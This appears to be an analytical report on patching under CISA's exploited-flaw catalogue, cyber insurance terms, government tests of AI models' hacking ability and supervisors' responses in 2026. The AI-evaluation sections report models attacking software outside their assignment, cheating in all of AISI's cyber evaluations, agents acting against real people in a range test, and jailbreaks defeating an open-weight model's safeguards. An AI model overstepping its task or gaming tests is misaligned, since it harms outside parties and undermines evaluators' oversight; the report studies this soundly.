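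Listed flaws differ from others in ways that would speed up repairs anyway, so the difference between 174 and 621 days does not measure the effect of CISA's list. Attackers are known to use listed flaws, and the worst make the news. They are also more severe, with nearly 60% of those in Edwards's sample rated critical, compared with 30% of the rest. When he compared flaws of similar severity, organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws, listing made almost no difference. Either listing does little by itself, or companies ignore CISA when the severity score is low.

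The data on ransomware give another reason for doubt. Organisations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times as fast if ransomware gangs had used them. CISA did not begin publishing which flaws these were until October 2023, so for most of the study period organisations must have been responding to something else, such as news of attacks or warnings from suppliers.

The comparison between agencies and other organisations is more informative, because both groups saw the same list and headlines. It suggests that a binding deadline achieves more than a voluntary one. But all the data come from 2023, so they can't rule out that agencies were already faster before the directive. An earlier order, BOD 19-02, required them to fix critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems, the systems that Bitsight scans.

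To isolate the effect of listing, a researcher would need to compare listed flaws with similar flaws that attackers were also exploiting but that CISA had not yet listed:

*effect of listing = change in repair rate at listed flaws − change over the same weeks at similar unlisted flaws*

For example, suppose companies were fixing 5% of the remaining copies of a flaw each week before CISA listed it, and 15% afterwards. If the rate for similar unlisted flaws rose from 5% to 9% over the same weeks, the effect of listing would be 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points a week. Old flaws such as the one in Exim would make a good test. Publicity about its discovery in 2010 had faded long before March 2022, so a burst of repairs just after the listing would probably be due to the listing.

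Finding similar unlisted flaws is difficult. A researcher could match flaws by their score in EPSS, a public system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each one. But EPSS uses KEV listing as an input (Barracuda, *The KEV gap*, 2026), so the researcher would have to use scores calculated before the listing. A researcher could also match flaws by the date attackers first used them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined these dates in public records and found that most were just the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw.

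No published study appears to have made this comparison. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review, expected CISA's directives to have affected organisations but found little data to test this. The nearest attempt is another Bitsight study, Al Rashid's *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month*, which looked at CISA's alerts rather than its catalogue. It tracked 140 flaws across 101,201 companies and found that companies usually fixed about 5% of the unfixed cases each month. At that rate, half of the companies affected by a flaw would still have it after nearly 14 months.

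Some serious flaws disappeared much faster, and Al Rashid compared these with CISA's alerts. Companies rapidly fixed 21 of the 38 flaws that CISA had covered (55%), but only 12 of the other 102 (12%). They also rapidly fixed 38% of the flaws discussed on Twitter, compared with 14% of the rest. Tweets don't require anyone to patch, so the Twitter result probably reflects publicity, or the fact that people discuss the most dangerous flaws. The same factors may explain much of the apparent effect of CISA's alerts. Listing a flaw therefore probably speeds up patching at companies that aren't required to act on it, but by much less than the 3.5-fold difference that Bitsight reported.

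### Slower repairs in 2025

Newer data come from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, published in March 2026 and expanded in May. Qualys sells software that finds and patches flaws. It analysed more than a billion records, each covering one listed flaw on one machine, from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Its best-known finding is that the share of the catalogue's critical flaws still open seven days after listing rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025.

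An appendix covers listed flaws of every severity and shows a less simple trend:

| Listed flaws still open | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days after CISA listed them | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 7 days after the organisation's scanner found them | 62.1% | 63.5% | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| 28 days after listing | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 364 days after listing | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
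| Total records (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |

In 2025, companies fixed a smaller share of flaws within a week of listing than in 2022, but a larger share within a month and within a year. They also fixed a slightly larger share within a week of a scanner detecting the flaw. Qualys warns that 2022 was unusual because organisations were dealing with the catalogue for the first time. Companies did worse in 2025 than in 2024 on every measure, but the decline was much smaller when measured from detection rather than from listing. Companies that fixed a flaw typically took nine days from detection in both years.

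Writing for Qualys, Abbasi (2026) argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders worked as hard as before but had far more to do. The number of records rose by 78% in a year. A drop in the share of early repairs was also part of the change, from 16.6% of cases fixed before CISA listed the flaw in 2024 to 12.1% in 2025. Qualys counts these cases as fixed on the day of listing. The telecoms company Verizon, which used the Qualys data in its annual report on data breaches, also found that repairs had slowed. The typical time to patch a listed flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Alex Pinto, lead author of the Verizon report, said it was now "impossible" for IT teams to patch faster at these volumes.

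The two firms measured repair times differently, so their figures don't show that companies became much faster after Bitsight's study. In 2025 the median repair in the Qualys data came 13 days after listing, compared with Bitsight's 174 days from detection. Qualys studied its own customers, who have paid for a tool that finds flaws, and its median leaves out flaws they never fixed. It also counts every machine, including laptops that can update themselves. Bitsight looked at organisations from outside, whether or not they had such a tool.

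Both firms could gain from showing that companies patch too slowly. Bitsight sells ratings of companies' security, and Qualys concludes that only automated patching, which it sells, can close the gap. That interest may have influenced Qualys's decision to lead with critical flaws, for which the share still open after seven days and after 30 days rose. The improvement since 2022 in the share still open after 28 days appears only in the appendix, which covers listed flaws of every severity. The worsening from 2024 to 2025 is harder to dismiss, because it also appears in that broader data at every interval Qualys measured.

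### Criticisms of the list

A common complaint is that CISA lists flaws too late. *Boundary Devices and Plugins Prompt Timely Remediation*, by the cyber insurer Coalition, compares the catalogue with 34 alerts that Coalition sent to policyholders from November 2025 to February 2026. For the flaws that CISA had listed, Coalition's alerts came an average of 6.7 days earlier, and 18 days earlier for one flaw in SmarterMail, an email server program. CISA had not yet listed the rest. Coalition has a commercial reason to publicise this, and an insurer that warns of likely attacks will be earlier than an agency that waits for proof of them.

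CISA says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of learning that attackers have exploited a flaw. Listings can still lag behind attacks, because attackers may have been at work for weeks before anyone told CISA. Even prompt listing would come too late to prevent some attacks. Of 52 prominent flaws for which Qualys had full records, attackers exploited half before public disclosure. The delay is also hard to measure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 1,041 exploitation dates that fell on days when a catalogue was listing or importing a backlog, so those dates are weak evidence of when attacks began.

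Barracuda, a security company, found that EPSS scores gave earlier warning of roughly one in five flaws on the KEV list, by an average of 201 days. It concluded that the KEV listing was still the first solid signal for the rest.

The catalogue also has gaps. GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, a European project that combines several lists of exploited flaws, contains 3,135 flaws, while one copy of CISA's catalogue had 1,371. The copies may date from different times, and other lists may accept weaker evidence, so the difference is only a rough guide to what CISA misses. CISA leaves out flaws that have no clear remedy, because it orders federal agencies to fix the flaws it lists. Edwards suspects that it also leaves out flaws unlikely to affect those agencies, such as one in the game Minecraft. If so, the list gives less protection to companies that use software the government doesn't use.

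Other critics worry that companies fix the flaws on the list and neglect the others. CISA tells organisations not to base their decisions on the list alone, and the directive did not release agencies from their other patching duties. Abbasi found that the companies with the best records use their own threat intelligence to patch flaws that attackers are likely to exploit, days or weeks before CISA lists them.

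Early repairs, which companies made without CISA's prompting, rose by 30% to 63.7 million. The number of flaws that needed fixing grew faster, so the share repaired early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. That fall does not show that more companies were waiting for the list.

### Insurers' scans and alerts

Insurers adopted the idea behind the catalogue, that companies should fix exploited flaws first, more clearly than they adopted the catalogue itself. Chubb's *Stay Ahead* (2024), a factsheet for British customers, cites BOD 22-01 to explain why fast patching matters. It says Chubb scans for critical flaws and alerts affected customers who have registered for the service when exploitation is highly likely, without requiring a KEV listing. Chubb sends these alerts by email and follows up by email and phone. Chubb's *Cyber threat intelligence* page says the company concentrates on the less than 1%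 of flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

Coalition calls KEV a "vital industry benchmark" but considers it too slow to rely on. Its security team sends alerts when attackers are exploiting a flaw or seem about to, and only to policyholders who run the affected software. These targeted alerts address a weakness of KEV, which leaves each company to work out whether it has the product. In the four months Coalition described, 97% of policyholders received no alert. More than half of those it did alert had 25 or fewer employees, and businesses of that size rarely have anyone whose job is to read KEV.

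These documents show that insurers monitor exploited flaws and contact customers about them, but not how many customers then patch. HeroDevs' *Cyber Insurance and End-of-Life Software* (2026) cites Coalition figures that suggest some don't. In 2024, 614 businesses suffered ransomware attacks after declining to fix critical problems that Coalition had found before insuring them. They lost $307 million, or about $500,000 each. Without figures for businesses that did fix such problems, we can't tell how much the repairs would have saved.

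HeroDevs also claims that insurance applications have grown from 20 or 30 questions before 2022 to between 40 and 60, and that insurers check the answers about patching against scans. This is plausible, but HeroDevs sells support for outdated software and benefits if its readers fear a difficult renewal. It attributes the stricter checks to ransomware losses and two widespread 2021 flaws in Microsoft Exchange and the logging software Log4j, rather than to any government list.

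### Policies that pay less for old flaws

Some insurers go beyond advice and reduce cover when a customer leaves a flaw unpatched. Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) describes an optional clause, the Neglected Software Exploit Endorsement, that gives the policyholder 45 days to patch any flaw in the National Vulnerability Database. This database is the US government's general list of software flaws, and it had more than 160,000 entries at about that time. After 45 days, the policyholder bears part of the loss, and its share can rise at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days.

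The shares vary by policy. A policyholder might have to bear 10% of a loss from day 46, 25% from day 90 and 50% from day 180. If an attack through an unpatched flaw costs £200,000, the company would then pay £20,000 if the attack happens on day 60 but £100,000 if it happens on day 200. The clause reduces moral hazard because delay now costs the company money. It also protects Chubb against accumulation risk from a widely used program that many customers have failed to patch.

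Chubb's brochure dates from October 2021, the month before CISA published the KEV catalogue, so the catalogue cannot have inspired this clause. Chubb's *Systemic cyber risk* says the company may add the clause for policyholders with weak patching practices, rather than applying it to everyone.

Other insurers have used stricter terms, according to Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer. He said in Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025) that some policies deny a claim if the customer has left a flaw with a severity score of 8 unpatched for 30 days, and that such exclusions were common among British and Canadian insurers during the hard market. Henriques was describing his competitors, but the Australian law firm Allens independently reported similar terms in *Monitoring your systems and addressing vulnerabilities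 may be essential to preserving insurance* (2023). It said policies with these conditions generally allow a set number of days after a patch appears before they limit or exclude cover.

Coalition used CISA's data to argue against the exclusions in *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs*, which counted 61,764 flaws with a score of 8 or more in July 2025. CISA knew of attacks on only 732 of them, or about 1 in 84. Around 60% of Coalition's policyholders had at least one flaw that could trigger such an exclusion.

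An insurer could narrow the exclusion to flaws in the KEV catalogue, which would direct its customers' effort to the flaws that attackers use. But the exclusion's time limit would then run only from the date CISA listed a flaw, sometimes weeks after the attacks began, and the exclusion would never apply to flaws missing from the list. None of the Chubb or Coalition documents described here makes cover depend on the catalogue.

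### Contracts and lawsuits

Government purchasing has brought the catalogue into some companies' contracts. Under BOD 22-01, a commercial cloud provider that hosted a federal system had to tell the agency it served about any flaws in the catalogue that it had not fixed, and the agency remained responsible for compliance. These providers had to meet CISA's deadlines to do business with the agencies. *To Patch or Not to Patch* says it is conceivable that other commercial contracts also require timely patching, but gives no figures.

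A company's promise to patch can become a condition of its insurance cover even if the policy does not exclude old flaws. AXIS's *Cyber Ransomware Supplemental Application* (2023) states that the applicant's answers will form part of any policy the insurer issues. If an answer is false, the insurer may try to cancel the policy after an attack.

In 2015 Columbia Casualty, an American insurer, tried to void the policy of the hospital operator Cottage Health. HeroDevs reports that the insurer had asked in its application materials whether Cottage checked for security patches every week and installed them within 30 days. Columbia argued that even a careless error in the application was enough to void the policy, according to Inside Privacy's *Cyber insurer seeks to void data breach coverage*. Reed Smith's *Pressure points in cyber insurance policies revealed in litigation* (2023) describes a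 2022 case in which the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. According to HeroDevs, the two sides agreed to a court order that cancelled the policy from the start.

A company that tells its insurer it fixes every flaw in the KEV catalogue on time, and then doesn't, could face the same argument that insurers made in the Cottage Health and Travelers cases. The insurer could check the company's claim against an exact date in the catalogue. Neither of those cases involved the catalogue, because the Cottage Health dispute began six years before CISA published it and the Travelers suit was not about patching.

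## What governments measured in AI models, 2023 to 2026

The KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. A capability evaluation measures what an AI model could do for an attacker, so it can give earlier warning, though the attacks may never happen. AISI began in 2023 by asking models questions. In 2026 it was having them attack simulated company networks, and the best models took over one of those networks in most of their attempts.

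### From chat questions to simulated networks

In the earliest tests, an evaluator questioned a model about hacking. By September 2024, AISI was also using a quicker method, which was to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. Such tests are cheap to run, but a model can describe an attack correctly without being able to carry it out.

Capture-the-flag tasks deal with this problem because the model has to break into something to find the flag, a string of characters that the evaluator can easily check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time, sorted by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience. Another 19 need a practitioner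 with up to ten years, and the last eight need an expert with more than that.

US AISI (2024), which became CAISI the following year, also used such tasks when it tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 on a public set called Cybench.

In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and none completed an expert-level one before April 2025. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But a real intruder also has to get from one machine to the next, keep track of stolen passwords and recover from dead ends, sometimes for days, so AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether models can do this.

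### How The Last Ones works

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to exploit a chain of planted weaknesses until it controls the whole network. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of complete takeovers.

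Each attempt ends when the model has used a set number of tokens, now usually 100 million. This limit greatly affects the result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of completed steps, with no sign of a plateau.

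At the developer's prices, a full attempt of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is cheap compared with paying a human expert for about 20 hours of work.

### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. It also solved about 93% of practitioner tasks, 85% of apprentice tasks and 95% of the easiest ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI gave the model 20 times as many tokens for the practitioner and expert levels, which is probably why it did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks.

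The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step test. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. That means its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of its advantage came from the three complete runs.

Ten attempts are also a small sample. The model succeeded in three, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%. The results show much more clearly that it could finish the range than how often it would.

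A real company would be harder to attack than the range, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, and real attacks often fail before getting that far. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once somebody had given it access and told it to attack. The model failed AISI's test on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test was a poor measure of its skill with industrial equipment.

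AISI gave organisations ordinary advice, including a recommendation to keep full logs. The range that Mythos Preview took over lacked this kind of monitoring, so a company that keeps logs and has someone read them is not much like the network in the test.

### How fast the scores rose

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance in about a quarter of comparisons. The first successes on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a company that followed only new product names would have missed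 this change.

AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. It measures the length of each capture-the-flag task by how long a human expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. AISI then runs the model on all the tasks, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

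If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then

*horizon after t months = horizon now × 2^(t ÷ d)*

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it nearly three times as long after a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon almost six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably outperformed both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

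Leaving out any one model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research non-profit, has published results that imply a similar rate for software engineering tasks, with a doubling every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research tested offensive cyber skills with ten professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

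The length of the horizon is much less certain than its direction. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Later in 2026, AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in May's set took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure extrapolates beyond that set. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. The estimate that capability "doubles every 4.7 months" therefore depends on how much computation AISI allowed, and it does not imply that cyber insurance claims will double too.

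### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on their own systems, where they can refuse requests and ban users. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. CAISI has focused on Chinese open-weight models.

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, treating models as students and test tasks as questions:

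*chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a points scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. In April 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

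These points cover five subjects, including mathematics and science. On the only cyber test, a set of hard capture-the-flag tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, Opus 4.6 46% and GPT-5.5 71%. CAISI allowed about a million tokens per task, and AISI's work on computing budgets suggests that all three models could have scored higher with more tokens.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap was about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. The difference shows what a government test can add, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept some of the tests private.

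In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a stronger open-weight model from another Chinese company. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a flawed version and the patch that fixes it, then must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. On the capture-the-flag tasks, however, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 71% to 66%, so which model appears most dangerous depends on the test.

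CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI agreed about capture-the-flag tasks, but on another test, The Last Ones, it found GLM-5.2 closer to a model almost seven months older. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind closed models, and the gap had since shortened. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

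The next test came within weeks, when AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, before the planned release of the model's weights. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. By then, four publicly available closed models had also done so, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

| Model on The Last Ones | Who could use it | Average steps, where the evaluators gave a figure | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
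|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The public, with safeguards | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Selected organisations | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Selected organisations | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by download after release | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, the most serious outcome is running code of the model's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points means little.

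Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, quotes that assessment and reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but CAISI had already found that, on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 never refused to help build attacks.

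Two more tests appeared in late October. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute then reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). A government test may have led some companies to raise their security budgets that autumn because of GLM-5.3, but the developer's own warning came a month before the first government test.

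### GPT-6 Astra

In a test published on 28 September 2026, AISI examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its assignment while working on a cyber security task. Another language model simulated the surroundings, and AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. According to *GPT-6 Astra Asked Permission* (Hinton, 2026), Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

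Telling Astra in one extra line of instructions that anything unlisted was out of bounds cut complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios where it strayed most often. A security chief can use this finding when deciding what to allow the company's own AI agents to do, but it is much less useful for estimating how well a criminal could use Astra against the company. AISI announced no score for Astra on The Last Ones in its posts up to 26 October.

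The best published evidence on how AI models could help criminals comes from a private evaluator, Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, though not in fully hardened ones, and concluded that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

### From a score to a loss

A security chief can reasonably conclude from these results that an intruder with a foothold in a small, poorly monitored network no longer needs much expertise to take over the rest, which is a good reason to find out how long such an intruder would go unnoticed. An underwriter can use the results to write better questions for applicants, such as who responds to alarms at night. However, 3 successes in 10 attempts does not mean a 30% chance of a claim.

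To get from the score to a premium, an underwriter would need something like this:

*new expected loss = old expected loss × [(1 − a) + a × v × s × l]*

Here *a* is the share of attackers who obtain and use the model. Using it multiplies the number of attacks they make by *v*, their success rate against this company by *s*, and the average loss when they succeed by *l*. The figures below are invented and use the company from the beginning, which has an expected loss of £4,000 a year.

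| Case | a | v | s | l | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences, few attackers use the model | 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 | £4,800 |
| Weak defences, few attackers use the model | 20% | 2 | 3 | 1 | £8,000 |
| Weak defences, each successful attack costs more | 20% | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | £10,400 |
| Weak defences, most attackers use the model | 60% | 2 | 3 | 1 | £16,000 |

The same model, with the same test score, raises the expected loss by a fifth in one case and quadruples it in another. The Last Ones provides evidence about *s* only for a company with almost no defences.

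The share of attackers who use a model depends first on access. In May 2026 only about 40 organisations could use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and OpenAI gave versions with fewer restrictions only to vetted defenders. The evaluators tested closed models with some safeguards off, so the scores describe versions that an ordinary criminal cannot buy. Safeguards can fail, however. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber restrictions. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI might notice the account first.

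Open-weight models remove most of these obstacles, so the delay of 4 to 7 months matters to an insurer. A one-year policy sold in April 2026 would run until April 2027, long enough for open-weight models to catch up with much of what Mythos Preview could do. AISI warned that the past delay might not predict how quickly they would match such a large jump. But in September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had already arrived.

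Criminals with access to these models may not change their methods, particularly if stolen passwords already earn them enough. Some attackers have adopted AI, however. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 report on the first known espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, published five months before any model finished The Last Ones. Low prices may encourage others. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and AISI put the cost of a full attempt at its range at $46. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, a takeover would cost about $460 in computation. Establishing how many criminals use AI this way is a job for investigators and claims departments.

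In March 2026, just before the announcement of Mythos Preview, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, found that models could alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines but left warning signs, and that results varied widely from run to run. Irregular's figures for Astra suggest that stealth may improve more slowly than other skills. The firm measured a sharp increase in Astra's overall cyber ability, but its score for evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

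*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers against networks with and without an active defender. Without one, the attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases. When Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network, it shut the attacker out of all 15 machines within 48 minutes. It was less effective in a company network, but the attacker still took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines. Most small businesses have no such defender, human or AI, so these results are most relevant to companies that already spend a lot on security.

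No government test measures the loss from each attack. The Last Ones ends when the model controls the network, but the loss depends on what the attacker does next and whether the company has working backups. An AI model could lower the average loss by making it worthwhile to attack small firms, or raise it by completing a takeover before anyone notices. Insurers also face accumulation risk, which could matter more to them than any change in the average loss. Hinton pointed out in an insurance trade publication that an attack on shared software, like the one Astra attempted, could harm many policyholders who had never dealt with whoever was running the model.

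### Tests that the models have outgrown

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that their results no longer show which is more capable. AISI's capture-the-flag set was nearly saturated by May 2026. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company had found public cyber tests "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it benefits if people think existing tests are inadequate, but AISI's results support his claim.

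Saturation is a particular problem for anyone who prices risk. If the next model finishes The Last Ones in 10 of 10 attempts, an underwriter will not know whether it is slightly or far better than its predecessor. The underwriter could also mistake a series of top scores for a sign that the threat has stopped growing.

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that obtains a flag by an unintended shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks, so a high score needs checking against the record of what the model did.

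AISI plans to replace its undefended ranges with hardened ones with active monitoring, tools that detect attacks on individual machines, and real-time responses to intrusions. It also plans to track how well AI-assisted searches find flaws in real systems. These tests would give insurers evidence about well-protected customers, who probably buy much of the cover. AISI had posted no results from a defended range by late October.

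More realistic tests are also riskier to run. In July, AI agents in one of AISI's range tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations over the internet. In its *Incident Report*, AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. Its new advice to businesses was to treat outside code with caution, make cyber security a board responsibility, and require suppliers to meet the Cyber Essentials standard.

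In the United States, CAISSI still leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide that is relevant to the gap between scores and losses. The guide covers how to measure "uplift", or how much more people can do with a model than without it. For example, an uplift test could compare how many novices break into a network with the model's help and how many do so with ordinary tools. An underwriter could use the difference to estimate *s*, though only for attackers and defences like those in the test.

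## What supervisors told banks and insurers after April 2026

Financial supervisors began reacting to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, long before anyone had worked out how to estimate potential losses from its test scores. The order of events over the next week narrows down what could have prompted their reaction.

### Seven days in April

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned.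 JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. His bank was one of the few companies that already had access to the model, through Project Glasswing.

The meeting became public on 9 April, when two unnamed sources described it in Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, then confirmed it on television. He said the bankers were already in town for other meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). But Bloomberg's sources said officials had arranged this one at short notice. Some of those sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about the whole financial system, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the Trump administration's legal fight with Anthropic.

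On Friday 10 April the Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks to discuss Mythos. That week Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model and found it the most capable it had ever evaluated for cyber. "We've taken action based on our findings," he added, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. AISI published its evaluation on Monday 13 April.

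The American meeting took place six days before AISI published its results, so it cannot have been a response to them. It could have been a response to private information, because Anthropic had discussed the model's cyber abilities with US officials before the release, but Bloomberg's sources mentioned no government test. Hassett said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests that the US government had not finished its assessment when it called the meeting.

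The British case is less clear. Narayan revealed AISI's main finding before AISI published it on 13 April, so measuring the test's effect from that date starts too late, as with the 2009 bank stress test. By the time Narayan's remarks appeared, the Bank of England was already preparing to discuss Mythos with the industry, the Treasury and the NCSC. AISI's publication therefore did not prompt that meeting, though its private findings may have.

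Some tightening was coming regardless of the announcement. On 1 April, six days earlier, the Bank had told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber tests of the financial sector. *Cyber Resilience in Financial Services* (2026), published by the law firm BCLP on 7 April, the day of the announcement, already described 2026 as a regulatory turning point.

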